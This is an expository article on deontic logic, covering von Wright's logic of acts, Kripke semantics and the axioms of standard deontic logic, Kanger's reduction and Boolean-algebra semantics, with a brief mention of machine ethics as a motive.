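# Deontic logic as a formal basis for machine ethics: possible-worlds and Boolean-algebra semantics of obligation and permission

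## Obligation, permission and the algebra of "and", "or" and "not"

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition, and of what follows from claims about them. If a borrower must return a car by noon, she may not keep it until evening, and the same reasoning applies to anything else she might borrow. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding". Medieval philosophers worked out parts of the subject, but the modern field dates from 1951, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published *Deontic Logic* in the journal *Mind*. It is applied mainly to morality, law, the rules of organisations and computer security. In this century some researchers have also wanted to build such a logic into machines.

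That last ambition belongs to machine ethics, the attempt to give machines an ethical dimension. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium in 2005 that helped to define the field. In its abstract, AAAI distinguished machine ethics, which covers how machines behave towards their users and other machines, from computer ethics, which covers matters such as hacking and software property. Anderson and Anderson give the practical motive in their introduction to *Machine Ethics*, a later collection, where they write that people need grounds for trusting a machine because they cannot supervise its every move without losing the benefit of its autonomy. Some researchers looked for those grounds in logic, and the contents list of AAAI (2005) includes a paper called "Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic". Once people have written the rules as formulas, "this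 action is permitted" becomes a statement to derive, and a second program can check the derivation line by line without trusting the machine that produced it, though no proof can settle whether the rules are good. Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the reviewers had turned down, complained in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper on implementation but one relied on logic, and that the meeting had neglected reinforcement learning.

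### Three operators, one of them basic

Let p stand for a sentence such as "the car is back by noon". Then Op means that it is obligatory that p, Pp that it is permitted that p, and Fp that it is forbidden that p. With the help of "not" (¬), any one of the three is enough to define the other two. Starting from O:

- Pp = ¬O¬p: something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
- Fp = O¬p: something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

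The first definition can also be reversed to give Op = ¬P¬p, so logicians call O and P duals. "Necessary" and "possible" are duals in the same way, as are "all" and "some". Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, found that 14th-century philosophers used these equivalences. They also quote Leibniz, who defined the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do and the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. Obligation differs from necessity, though, because whatever is necessary is true, while people often break obligations, so p does not follow from Op.

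This scheme rests on two unstated assumptions. One is that obligations never conflict, so Op and O¬p are never both true. The traditional division of everything into the obligatory, the forbidden and the optional depends on this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) shows this by deriving the division from the assumption and the assumption from the division.

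The other assumption is that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Von Wright (1967), in *Deontic Logics*, separated the two halves of the duality and doubted this one. It seems to follow from the meanings of the words that a permitted thing is not forbidden. The converse looks more like a legal policy, related to the maxim that there is no crime without a law. Before any legislature had considered whether a website may store its users' searches, for instance, the law may have left the question undecided. A logic that defines P as "not O not" cannot represent that case. Several of the logics of action in later sections allow for it by treating permission and prohibition as separate primitives.

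### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Deontic logicians distinguish ought-to-be from ought-to-do, for which von Wright used the German terms *Sein-sollen* and *Tun-sollen*. "Nobody in this city ought to be sleeping outdoors" is an example of ought-to-be, since it is a judgement about a state of affairs and doesn't specify who must act. "Jones ought to help his neighbours" is about an agent and an act, so it is an example of ought-to-do.

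The well-known Meinong-Chisholm reduction defines what an agent ought to do in terms of what ought to be the case. Jane ought to bring it about that p exactly when it ought to be the case that Jane brings it about that p. Making "brings it about that" explicit separates claims that are easily confused in English. If Jane ought not to bring it about that a candle is lit, she complies even if she stands aside while somebody else lights it. If she ought to bring it about that the candle is not lit, she also has to stop others from lighting it, perhaps by locking it in a box. Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, argued that the reduction itself is wrong, and his argument comes up again with the logics of agency.

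### Von Wright's logic of acts

Von Wright's 1951 system is a logic of ought-to-do, in which "obligatory" and "permitted" apply to types of act, such as theft or smoking. They do not apply to a particular theft on a particular night, which he calls an "act-individual". Acts combine as sentences do. An agent performs ¬A exactly when she does not perform A, A ∧ B when she performs both, and A ∨ B when she performs at least one. Von Wright takes permission (P) as basic and defines "A is forbidden" (FA) as ¬PA and "A is obligatory" (OA) as ¬P¬A.

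Can one work out whether a compound act is permitted from the status of its parts? For negation, no. In a smoking compartment a passenger may refrain from smoking and may also smoke; in a non-smoking compartment he may refrain and may not smoke. So the permission to refrain carries no information about smoking. Conjunction fails as well: someone may be free to promise a gift, and free not to give it, without being free to promise it and then not give it. Disjunction is the exception. In a reading room, von Wright held, "speaking loudly or smoking" is permitted if and only if at least one of the two is. He laid down three principles:

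- **Deontic distribution:** P(A ∨ B) ↔ (PA ∨ PB).
- **Permission:** PA ∨ P¬A. Any act is permitted or its negation is.
- **Deontic contingency:** logic alone does not make the tautologous act A ∨ ¬A obligatory, or the contradictory act A ∧ ¬A forbidden.

Von Wright did not find the second principle obvious. If A and ¬A are both forbidden, an agent is forbidden to act in any way at all, since whatever she does, she does one or the other. It is unclear whether this is illogical or only harsh, because a property and its negation can both be empty if nothing exists. Von Wright settled the matter by reading "¬A is forbidden" as "A is obligatory". Denying the principle then makes a single act both obligatory and forbidden, and he thought that ordinary speakers reject such talk. This is an appeal to usage, not a proof. A woman who has made two promises that she cannot both keep might say that the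 same act is both obligatory and forbidden for her.

He left the third principle undecided because he found nothing in usage or logic to settle it. Most of his successors took a position on it, and in the standard system that followed, every tautology is obligatory.

The distribution principle gives the system a mechanical test for logical truth. There are four ways to perform or omit two acts A and B: A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B, ¬A ∧ B and ¬A ∧ ¬B. Every compound of A and B is equivalent to a disjunction of some of these four conjunctions, so whether it is permitted depends only on which of the four are permitted. Of the 16 possible combinations, the principle of permission excludes the one in which all four are forbidden, which leaves 15 to tabulate. For n acts there are 2ⁿ such conjunctions.

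Von Wright's example was the inference from OA and O(A → B) to OB: if someone ought to do A, and doing A commits her to B, then she ought to do B. The first premise, OA, means that ¬A is not permitted, which rules out ¬A ∧ B and ¬A ∧ ¬B. The second premise rules out A ∧ ¬B. The conclusion, OB, means that ¬B is not permitted, which requires ruling out A ∧ ¬B and ¬A ∧ ¬B. The premises already rule out both, so the inference is valid. Only A ∧ B is left, and by the principle of permission it must be permitted.

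### From acts to propositions

Few logicians kept applying obligation and permission to acts. Arthur Prior, Alan Ross Anderson, Stig Kanger and Jaakko Hintikka had all switched to propositions by 1957, and von Wright soon did too. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally had built a propositional system as early as 1926, but it implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case, and it found few followers.

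Part of the reason for the move to propositions was expressive power. In the 1951 language "A" names an act, so "A → OA" is as ungrammatical as "if to run, then it is obligatory to run". O also cannot apply to OA, because OA is a sentence and not the name of an act. Worst of all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* points out, the language has no formula for a violation. With propositions, a violation can be written as Op ∧ ¬p, "p is obligatory and p is false". Von Wright had also used the same symbols to combine acts and to combine sentences, so the change barely altered the notation, as Castro and Kulicki observe in *Deontic Logics based on Boolean Algebra*. In 1967 he still offered a reading of O that implied an agent, "it is obligatory to see to it that".

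Goranko (2020), in *How deontic logic ought to be*, thinks the step made some of the old problems worse, because realistic normative reasoning mixes facts, actions and norms, which do not all obey the same logical laws. For example, smoking in the building is forbidden and Chuck is in the building, so Chuck may not smoke; Chuck is smoking, so he is violating the rule. Goranko argues that norms should apply primarily to agents and their actions, as they did in von Wright's original logic. But he does not propose returning to that 1951 system. He gives his own language separate categories for actions, norms and propositions, thereby conceding that a logic of acts alone was too limited.

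### Boolean algebras

Whichever side is right, compounds of acts and compounds of propositions both obey the laws that George Boole found for "and", "or" and "not". A Boolean algebra is any set with two distinguished elements, 0 and 1, and three operations that obey those laws: × for "and", + for "or", and − for "not". These laws include x × −x = 0, x + −x = 1 and −(x × y) = −x + −y. Each of × and + also distributes over the other, so x + (y × z) = (x + y) × (x + z), a law that does not hold for ordinary numbers.

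The standard example of a Boolean algebra is the collection of all subsets of a set. For instance, W = {a, b, c} has eight subsets, from the empty set ∅ to W itself. They satisfy every law when × is intersection, + is union, − is complement in W, 0 is ∅ and 1 is W. Algebraic deontic logic relies mainly on four further notions.

- **Order.** x ≤ y means that x × y = x. For sets this is inclusion: {a} ≤ {a, b}, while neither of {a} and {b} lies below the other.
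- **Atom.** An atom is a smallest element other than 0. Here the atoms are {a}, {b} and {c}, and every element is the union of the atoms below it.
- **Filter.** A filter is a non-empty set of elements closed under × and under going up the order. The pair {a, b} and {a, b, c} is one.
- **Ideal.** An ideal is a non-empty set of elements closed under + and under going down the order. The elements ∅, {a}, {b} and {a, b} form one. Without {a, b} they would not, since the union of {a} and {b} would be missing.

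Castro and Kulicki apply this to actions by treating driving as the set of all the ways one can drive, fast or slow. "Driving and drinking" is then the intersection of two such sets. If drinking is permitted in a strong sense, every way of doing it is allowed, including drinking while driving. Strong permission therefore passes down the order, from an action to its more specific forms, and actions permitted in this sense form an ideal. Krister Segerberg built his logic of action on that observation. In the standard logic of propositions, obligation passes up the order. If p is obligatory, so is everything that p entails, and the obligatory propositions form a filter.

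Von Wright's procedure also looks less ad hoc in these terms. His four conjunctions are the atoms of the algebra that two independent acts generate, and each of the algebra's 16 elements corresponds to a subset of those atoms. The empty subset corresponds to 0, the contradictory act, and the principle of deontic contingency is a decision to leave its status open.

### Propositions as sets of worlds

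Possible worlds bring propositions into the same framework. A possible world is a way things might be, specified fully enough to determine whether each sentence under discussion is true. If the only sentences are p, "the car is back by noon", and q, "the borrower phoned ahead", there are four possible worlds.

| World | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true |
| w₂ | true | false |
| w₃ | false | true |
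| w₄ | false | false |

Each proposition can be identified with the set of worlds where it is true, so p is {w₁, w₂} and q is {w₁, w₃}. Negation is then complement, and ¬p is {w₃, w₄}. Conjunction is intersection, so p ∧ q is {w₁}. This is an atom, the proposition that describes w₁ completely. Disjunction is union, and one proposition entails another when its set is included in the other's. A tautology is true at all four worlds and a contradiction at none.

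If propositions are identified with sets of worlds, sentences that are true at the same worlds express the same proposition. "The car is back by noon" and "the car is back by noon, and the borrower either phoned ahead or did not" are two such sentences, so no operator on sets of worlds can make one obligatory without the other. Von Wright explicitly accepted this in 1967, with a rule that lets provably equivalent formulas replace each other inside O and P.

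On this picture, an obligation operator is a function that takes the set of worlds where p is true and returns the set of worlds where p is obligatory, which may be quite different. A Kripke model determines the second set from the first using a relation that specifies which worlds are acceptable from which.

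## Possible-worlds semantics: standard deontic logic

A Kripke model consists of a non-empty set W of possible worlds, a relation R between worlds, and an assignment V, which gives each sentence letter the set of worlds where it is true. The American logician Saul Kripke developed such models around 1960 for necessity and possibility. In the deontic version, "w R v" means that v is acceptable from w: everything that is obligatory at w is the case at v. "Not", "and" and "or" work at each world separately, as in ordinary logic. The truth of a deontic formula at w depends on the worlds acceptable from w:

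- Op is true at w if p is true at every world acceptable from w.
- Pp is true at w if p is true at one or more of them.
- Fp is true at w if p is true at none of them.

Only the first clause is a stipulation, since the other two follow from the definitions of P and F in terms of O. Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds one condition, that R is serial, which means that from every world at least one world is acceptable. A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model in which R is serial.

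Many logicians call the acceptable worlds "ideal". McNamara, in his handbook chapter *Deontic Logic*, cautions that this word can mislead, because people in an ideal world might do far more than their duty, whereas an acceptable world only has to be free of violations.

### A promise in two worlds

Let p be "the borrower keeps her promise", and take a model with two worlds. From each world, only world 2 is acceptable. She keeps her promise at world 2 and breaks it at world 1.

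| World | Acceptable from it | p | Op | Op → p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | false | true | false |
| 2 | 2 | true | true | true |

At world 1 the promise is binding, because she keeps it at the only acceptable world, but she breaks it at world 1. The formula for a violation, Op ∧ ¬p, is therefore true there, so "Op implies p" is not valid. ¬p is also true at world 1 while P¬p is false, so the fact that something happens does not make it permitted.

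Logics of necessity avoid this result by making R reflexive, so that every world is related to itself. Op → p is then valid, because p must be true at w whenever it is true at all the worlds related to w. In a deontic logic, reflexivity would make every world acceptable by its own standards, so no model could represent a broken promise. Seriality is weaker, requiring only that world 1 have some acceptable world, which need not be world 1 itself.

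### The axioms of SDL

SDL has three kinds of axiom and two rules:

- **Tautologies:** every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq).
- **D:** Op → Pp.
- **Modus ponens:** from p and p → q, infer q.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, so is Op.

Without axiom D, this system is K, the weakest normal modal logic. The D stands for "deontic". The necessitation rule applies only to theorems, so we can't infer that the borrower ought to be late from the fact that she is late.

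The axioms imply that whatever follows logically from an obligatory proposition is also obligatory. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. Obligations also combine. Since p → (q → (p ∧ q)) is a tautology, necessitation and two uses of K yield Op → (Oq → O(p ∧ q)). With q = ¬p, two conflicting obligations imply a single obligation to bring about a contradiction. The woman with two incompatible promises would probably not describe her position that way, and a later section discusses such cases.

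The rule of necessitation makes every tautology obligatory, which answers a question von Wright left open in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule as a convenience that few logicians have defended on its merits. In Kripke models, however, the rule always holds, because a tautology is true at every world, including every acceptable world, and is therefore obligatory. Anyone who rejects the rule must also change the semantics.

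### D and the serial relation

A frame consists of the worlds and relation of a Kripke model, without its assignment V. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every assignment V. Axiom D is valid on exactly the frames whose relation is serial.

Suppose R is serial and Op is true at some world w. By seriality, there is a world v acceptable from w. Since Op is true at w, p is true at v, so Pp is true at w. The argument holds for any w and V, so D is valid on the frame.

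Now suppose that R is not serial. Then there is a world w from which no world is acceptable. Op is true at w, because there is no acceptable world where p is false. But Pp is false at w, because there is no acceptable world where p is true. So D is false at w and is not valid on the frame.

CWoo (2013), in *modal logic D*, an entry in the online encyclopedia PlanetMath, proves the second half directly by choosing V so that p is true at exactly the worlds acceptable from w. Op is then true at w, so D yields Pp, which requires an acceptable world. Any V would work for D, but the choice matters for other axioms. *Frame Definability*, part of the Open Logic Project's free logic textbook, points out that a single model can make an axiom true at every world even though the model's relation lacks the matching property. Suppose two worlds agree on every sentence letter and each is acceptable only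 from the other. Every formula then has the same value at both worlds, so Op → p is true at both, although neither is acceptable from itself. If V instead makes p true at only one of them, Op → p fails at the other.

In a world with no acceptable alternatives, everything would be obligatory and nothing permitted. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his course text *Logic 2: Modal Logic*, finds such a scenario hard to make sense of and accepts D for that reason. He considers the objection that obligations can conflict, as when a man has promised to cook dinner but his child has an accident, and he cannot both cook and go to the hospital. Schwarz replies that the promise creates only a *prima facie* obligation, which other considerations can override, and that O should express what the man ought to do all things considered. He should go to the hospital, so there is no conflict. This defence of D requires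 someone to settle which obligation overrides the other before the logic applies, and it offers little help when neither outweighs the other.

SDL also has trouble with worlds that have no norms. One of Schwarz's exercises describes a world with no sentient beings and no laws, where one might want to hold that nothing is obligatory and nothing is permitted. SDL cannot describe such a world because it assumes that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, which von Wright doubted.

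### Obligations about obligations

Because O applies to propositions rather than acts, it can apply to a formula that already contains O. SDL implies very little about such formulas. Some logicians have added axioms for them, each of which corresponds to a condition on R.

| Axiom | Condition on R |
|---|---|
| 4: Op → OOp | Transitive: if w R v and v R u, then w R u |
| 5: Pp → OPp | Euclidean: if w R v and w R u, then v R u |
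| U: O(Op → p) | Every world that is acceptable from some world is acceptable from itself |

Axiom U expresses what sounds like a truism, that people ought to fulfil their obligations. To see why its condition suffices, take any v acceptable from w and suppose that Op is true at v. By the condition, v is acceptable from itself, so p is true at v. So Op → p is true at every world acceptable from w, which is what U requires. The two-world promise model meets the condition because world 2 is acceptable from itself.

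U is not a theorem of SDL because the law can differ between worlds, as an example from Schwarz shows. In one world the traffic laws require cyclists to wear top hats, and Norman is cycling there bareheaded. He is breaking the law of his own world but not the law of ours. If nobody there does anything else wrong, his world is acceptable from ours but not from itself, so U is false at our world. McNamara notes that if U is added as an axiom, any world that contains a violation of its own norms is unacceptable from every world. Unusually, U also makes a contingent proposition, Op → p, obligatory as a matter of logic.

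Axiom 4 fails for a similar reason. Suppose the law at w requires driving on the left. At v the law allows either side, but everyone drives on the left, and at u some people drive on the right. Then v is acceptable from w and u is acceptable from v, but u is not acceptable from w. Driving on the left is obligatory at w, but it is not obligatory at w that driving on the left be obligatory.

If we judge every world by one fixed set of norms, all these failures disappear. Whether v is acceptable then depends only on v, so R is transitive and Euclidean, and U follows. If some world satisfies the norms, R is also serial, and the resulting logic is KD45, which is SDL with axioms 4 and 5. Schwarz calls this conception of norms absolutist and the other relativist, and reports that the relativist one is more common among deontic logicians. The choice between SDL and KD45 affects only formulas in which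 one deontic operator stands inside another.

### Soundness and completeness

The axioms of SDL and its serial models define the same logic. Every theorem is valid on serial models (soundness), and every formula valid on serial models is a theorem (completeness). Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, state this as one case of a general theorem about modal axioms and their corresponding accessibility relations.

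Checking each axiom and rule is enough to prove soundness. K is valid because if p → q and p are both true at every acceptable world, so is q. D is valid by seriality, and both rules preserve validity. Because the system is sound, one countermodel is enough to show that a formula has no proof. For example, Op → p is false in the two-world model, so it cannot be derived from the axioms.

Completeness is harder to prove. It requires, for each formula A that SDL does not prove, a serial model with a world where A is false. Logicians construct a single model, the canonical model, in which every such formula is false at some world.

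1. **Worlds.** The worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas. A set is consistent if SDL derives no contradiction from it, and maximal if no further formula can join it without making it inconsistent. Every consistent set can grow into a maximal one, a fact known as Lindenbaum's lemma.
2. **Relation and assignment.** A set Δ is acceptable from Γ if Δ contains p whenever Γ contains Op. A sentence letter is true at Γ if it belongs to Γ.
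3. **Truth is membership.** By induction on its length, any formula is true at Γ exactly when Γ contains it. The delicate case is a formula Op that Γ does not contain. Take every q such that Γ contains Oq, and add ¬p. If this collection were inconsistent, necessitation and K would force Op into Γ. So it is consistent, and by Lindenbaum's lemma some acceptable world contains it. There p is false.
4. **Seriality.** The Open Logic Project's *Frame Completeness* shows how axiom D enters. Again take every q such that Γ contains Oq. If that collection were inconsistent, Γ would contain O⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, and by D it would contain P⊥. But ¬⊥ is a theorem, so by necessitation O¬⊥ is one too, and P⊥ contradicts it. The collection is therefore consistent, and a maximal set that extends it is acceptable from Γ.

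If SDL does not prove A, then {¬A} is consistent, so some world of the canonical model contains ¬A. A is false at that world, which completes the argument.

### How hard SDL is to compute

A computer can always determine whether a formula is a theorem of SDL. The problem is usually stated in terms of satisfiability. A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world of some serial model, and A is a theorem exactly when ¬A is not satisfiable. Halpern and Rêgo, building on a result that Richard Ladner published in 1977, classify the satisfiability problem as PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within such a limit. Computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case.

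The usual procedure works through the acceptable worlds one at a time. Consider a conjunction of obligations, permissions and plain facts. It is satisfiable if the facts are consistent with each other, if for each permission Pq there could be a world where q and everything obligatory are true together, and, where there are no permissions, if everything obligatory could be true together. Each of these worlds may raise further questions of the same form. Hemaspaandra, in *The Complexity of Poor Man's Logic*, has an example of how far this can go:

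POOp₁ ∧ POO¬p₁ ∧ O(POp₂ ∧ PO¬p₂) ∧ OO(Pp₃ ∧ P¬p₃)

Any model of this formula must contain at least eight worlds three steps from the starting world, one for each combination of truth values of p₁, p₂ and p₃. With n letters, the formula's length is polynomial in n, but any model must contain at least 2ⁿ worlds.

That blow-up depends on nested operators. Halpern and Rêgo prove that once axiom 5 is added, every satisfiable formula has a model with no more worlds than the formula has symbols, and that satisfiability is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. Satisfiability is therefore easier to decide in KD45 than in SDL, unless NP and PSPACE are equal. Since the two logics agree on all formulas without nested operators, rules without obligations about obligations are no harder to check in SDL than in KD45.

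Hemaspaandra found a larger reduction in complexity for another fragment. If formulas contain no "or", and "not" applies only to single letters, a program can decide satisfiability in SDL in polynomial time. Because of seriality, the program only needs to check the conjuncts in pairs. Without seriality, Op, O¬p and Pq are satisfiable two at a time but not all together, since a world with no acceptable alternatives satisfies the first two. In SDL, Op and O¬p are already unsatisfiable together. The fragment is too narrow for most practical purposes because it excludes nearly every rule with a condition in it, since "if p then q" is equivalent to "not p, or q".

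### Obligation as a kind of necessity

In the 1950s Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found a way to obtain SDL without treating obligation as basic, an idea that Leibniz had anticipated. Kanger's version uses an ordinary necessity operator □, its dual ◇ for possibility, and a single new sentence d, "all normative demands are met". He then defines

Op = □(d → p).

Something is obligatory if, necessarily, it holds whenever all demands are met. The logic for □ is K plus the axiom ◇d, which means that it is possible for all demands to be met. The distinctive parts of SDL follow from these assumptions.

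- **Necessitation.** If p is a theorem, so is d → p, and necessitation for □ gives □(d → p), which is Op.
- **K.** Assume □(d → (p → q)) and □(d → p). In propositional logic the two formulas inside the boxes imply d → q. By the rules for □, □(d → q) follows, which is Oq.
- **D.** Assume both Op and O¬p, that is, □(d → p) and □(d → ¬p). Together they imply □(d → (p ∧ ¬p)), and so □¬d. But ◇d means ¬□¬d, so the assumption is false. Hence Op implies ¬O¬p, which is Pp.

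The first two derivations need only the logic of □, while the third also needs the assumption that the demands can be met. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kanger's system proves the translation of a formula only if SDL proves the formula. In a model, a world is acceptable from w when it is possible relative to w and all demands are met there. The promise model fits this pattern if each world is possible relative to itself and to the other, and world 2 is the only world where all demands are met.

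Schwarz uses the example of a drowning child to show an advantage of separating possibility from demand. A passer-by ought to rescue the child, but in many worlds without any violation, no rescue happens because the child never fell in. If □ covers only worlds where the child is in the water, the rescue happens in every world without a violation, so it is obligatory.

The reduction has stronger consequences than SDL. If □(d → p) and ◇d, then ◇p, so whatever is obligatory is possible, a principle often attributed to Kant. Somebody who owes more than she could ever repay is then not obliged to repay it. Every necessary truth is also obligatory, because □p implies □(d → p). Anderson later tried to avoid this sort of result. His original definition made p obligatory if its falsity necessarily brings a sanction. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst, 2008) describes his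 1967 version, in which Op means ¬p → V, where the constant V stands for "the violation". The arrow is a relevant implication, which requires a real connection between the two sides.

The necessity operator raises a further difficulty. Most readers will assume that what is necessary is true, so that □p → p. One instance of this is □(d → p) → (d → p), which rearranges to d → (□(d → p) → p). Necessitation turns this into O(Op → p), the axiom U that SDL lacks. McNamara concludes that on its most plausible version the reduction makes SDL too weak. The top-hat example suggests that the fault is in the reduction instead. Because Kanger's definition uses a single sentence d for every world, it most naturally describes one fixed set of demands. U is plausible for such demands, but much less plausible for laws that vary from world to world.

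McNamara also shows that deontic logic collapses if one adds determinism in the form p → □p. Any true p is then necessary and therefore obligatory. Conversely, if Op were true and p false, ¬p would be necessary and therefore obligatory, which contradicts D. So p and Op are equivalent, much as in Mally's system of 1926. But the collapse depends on using the same □ to state determinism and to state that whatever is necessary is obligatory. If □ ranges over every logically possible world, and not only those that the past and the laws of nature leave open, a determinist has no reason to accept p → □p.

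The reduction may be circular as a definition of obligation, because "all normative demands are met" seems to mean that everyone fulfils every obligation. Reading d as "circumstances are ideal" avoids the circle but again makes acts beyond the call of duty obligatory. Anderson's appeal to sanctions also avoids it, though there seem to be obligations whose breach gives nobody a right to punish. These objections don't affect the proofs, but the axiom ◇d causes a more serious problem when the logic is applied. If the circumstances that □ holds fixed already include a wrong, such as a robbery that has taken place, then no possible world meets every demand. ◇d is then false, and everything becomes obligatory, including both helping the victim and leaving him alone. Logics that rank worlds from better to worse address this by defining obligation in terms of the best worlds that remain.

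## Standard deontic logic as a Boolean algebra with an operator

In a Kripke model, O works as a function on sets of worlds. Algebraic semantics keeps the function and drops the worlds. A modal algebra is a Boolean algebra with one extra operation, f, which interprets O and obeys two equations:

- f(1) = 1
- f(a × b) = f(a) × f(b)

Standard deontic logic (SDL) can be interpreted in a Boolean algebra with an operation f for obligation. If a is the proposition that the car is back by noon, f(a) is the proposition that it ought to be back by noon. The equation f(1) = 1 makes the tautology obligatory, and f(a ∧ b) = f(a) ∧ f(b) makes a conjunction obligatory exactly when both its parts are. To these two equations SDL adds f(0) = 0, which means that no contradiction is obligatory. Permission is the dual operation, g(a) = −f(−a). A formula is valid in an algebra if its value is 1 whichever elements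 its letters stand for.

Many logicians start from g instead. In his history of the field, *Mathematical Modal Logic*, Goldblatt (2005) states the theory for possibility operators, which must satisfy g(0) = 0 and g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). These are the two equations for f, rewritten using the definition of g.

### The axioms as equations

The second equation implies that obligation preserves the order. If a ≤ b, then a = a × b, so f(a) = f(a) × f(b), which means f(a) ≤ f(b).

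Axiom K, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), holds if f(a) × f(−a + b) ≤ f(b). The left side equals f(a × (−a + b)) by the second equation, which simplifies to f(a × b). Since a × b ≤ b, we have f(a × b) ≤ f(b).

Axiom D, Op → Pp, becomes f(a) ≤ g(a), or equivalently f(a) × f(−a) = 0. If obligations combine, so that f(a) × f(b) = f(a × b), then f(a) × f(−a) = f(a × −a) = f(0) for every a. D therefore holds for every proposition if and only if f(0) = 0. This means that obligations can conflict only if a contradiction can be obligatory.

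### Von Wright's principles as equations

Von Wright's 1951 principles were about acts, but they translate directly. His principle of deontic distribution, P(A ∨ B) ↔ (PA ∨ PB), is the equation g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). It follows from the second equation for f:

g(a + b) = −f(−a × −b) = −(f(−a) × f(−b)) = −f(−a) + −f(−b) = g(a) + g(b).

The principle of permission, PA ∨ P¬A, becomes g(a) + g(−a) = 1. Since g distributes over +, the left side equals g(a + −a), or g(1), so the principle reduces to g(1) = 1, which is again equivalent to f(0) = 0. Von Wright noted this simplification in 1967, writing that the axiom could also take the form Pt, where t is any tautology.

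Von Wright's principle of deontic contingency rejects f(1) = 1 as a law of logic. He left the question open because he lacked an argument, but the algebra bears on it. Since a = a + 0, distribution gives g(a) = g(a) + g(0), so if the contradictory act is permitted, every act is permitted and none is obligatory. Likewise, a ≤ 1 implies f(a) ≤ f(1), so if a code has any obligation, the tautologous act is obligatory too. Rejecting f(1) = 1 therefore makes a difference only for codes that require nothing. The principle allows less freedom than it seems to, but such codes are coherent and SDL excludes them.

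The remaining difference between the two systems is that von Wright's P takes an act and yields a statement, so his g maps an algebra of acts to a separate algebra of statements. The equations still make sense, but f(f(a)) is undefined because f applies to acts and f(a) is a statement.

In the 1960s logicians found a possible-worlds counterpart for algebras without f(1) = 1. To model systems such as E2, which has no theorem of the form "necessarily p", Kripke added "non-normal" worlds, where every formula that begins with the necessity operator is false and even a contradiction is possible. Lemmon (1966), in *Algebraic semantics for modal logics II*, mentions that the first part of his study had also covered a deontic version of E2. On a deontic reading, nothing is obligatory and everything is permitted in a non-normal world.

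### From a frame to an algebra

Every frame yields a modal algebra whose elements are all the sets of worlds. A world belongs to f(X) exactly when every world acceptable from it lies in X. The equation f(W) = W holds because every acceptable world lies in W, the set of all worlds. The equation f(X ∩ Y) = f(X) ∩ f(Y) holds because the worlds acceptable from a given world all lie in X ∩ Y exactly when they all lie in X and all lie in Y. A world belongs to f(∅) exactly when no world is acceptable from it, so f(∅) = ∅ if and only if the relation is serial.

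In the two-world promise model, only world 2 is acceptable from either world, so f(X) is the whole set if X contains 2 and empty otherwise.

| X | f(X), where X is obligatory | g(X), where X is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| {1} | ∅ | ∅ |
| {2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |

The proposition that the borrower keeps her promise is {2}. "Op implies p" would be valid if f(X) were included in X for every X. It fails in the third row, where f({2}) is {1, 2}, which is not included in {2}. The part of f({2}) outside {2} is f({2}) ∩ {1} = {1}, the world where the promise is binding and she breaks it.

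The last two columns agree because each world has exactly one acceptable world, so whatever is permitted is also obligatory. A model in which she may choose whether to phone ahead must have at least two acceptable worlds.

An assignment V gives each sentence letter a set of worlds, which is an element of this algebra. A formula is therefore valid on the frame exactly when it is valid in the frame's algebra, a result Goldblatt credits to Lemmon. Conditions on the relation become inequalities in the algebra. The relation is reflexive exactly when f(X) ⊆ X for every X, and transitive exactly when f(X) ⊆ f(f(X)) for every X. The table also gives a second way to check that axiom U, O(Op → p), is valid on the promise model. Op → p has the value {1, 2} in every row except the third, where its value is {2}, and f maps both values to {1, 2}.

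### What is obligatory at a world

Fix a world w and collect every X such that w belongs to f(X). These are the propositions that are obligatory at w, and the equations for f make them a proper filter, that is, a filter that doesn't contain 0:

- W is in the collection, because f(W) = W.
- If X and Y are in it, so is X ∩ Y, by the second equation.
- If X is in it and X ⊆ Y, so is Y, because f preserves the order.
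- ∅ is not in it, because f(∅) = ∅.

In a Kripke model, this filter has a smallest member, the set of worlds acceptable from w, and the obligatory propositions are the sets that include it. At either world of the promise model, the filter consists of {2} and {1, 2}. The permitted propositions are those that overlap the smallest member. Any proposition implied by a permitted one is also permitted, but the conjunction of two permitted propositions need not be. For example, phoning ahead and not phoning ahead may each be permitted, although their conjunction is impossible. The permitted propositions also do not form an ideal, unlike the strongly permitted actions in Segerberg's logic.

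The filter of obligatory propositions at w may contain neither X nor its complement, in which case X is optional at w. An ultrafilter is a proper filter that contains exactly one of a and −a for every element a. If the obligatory propositions at w form an ultrafilter, as they do in the promise model, nothing is optional at w.

### From an algebra back to a frame

We can recover a frame from a finite modal algebra by using its atoms as worlds. An atom y is acceptable from an atom x if y ≤ a for every element a with x ≤ f(a). For example, suppose an algebra has two atoms, c and d, with f(0) = f(c) = 0 and f(d) = f(1) = 1. Then c ≤ f(a) only when a is d or 1, and d is the only atom below both, so only d is acceptable from c. By the same calculation, only d is acceptable from d. This is the frame of the promise model, with c as world 1 and d as world 2.

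An infinite algebra may have no atoms at all. Bjarni Jónsson and Alfred Tarski solved this problem in a paper of 1951, building on Marshall Stone's representation of Boolean algebras by sets. In later terminology, their construction takes ultrafilters as worlds:

1. **Worlds.** The worlds are the ultrafilters of the algebra.
2. **Relation.** An ultrafilter t is acceptable from u if t contains a whenever u contains f(a).
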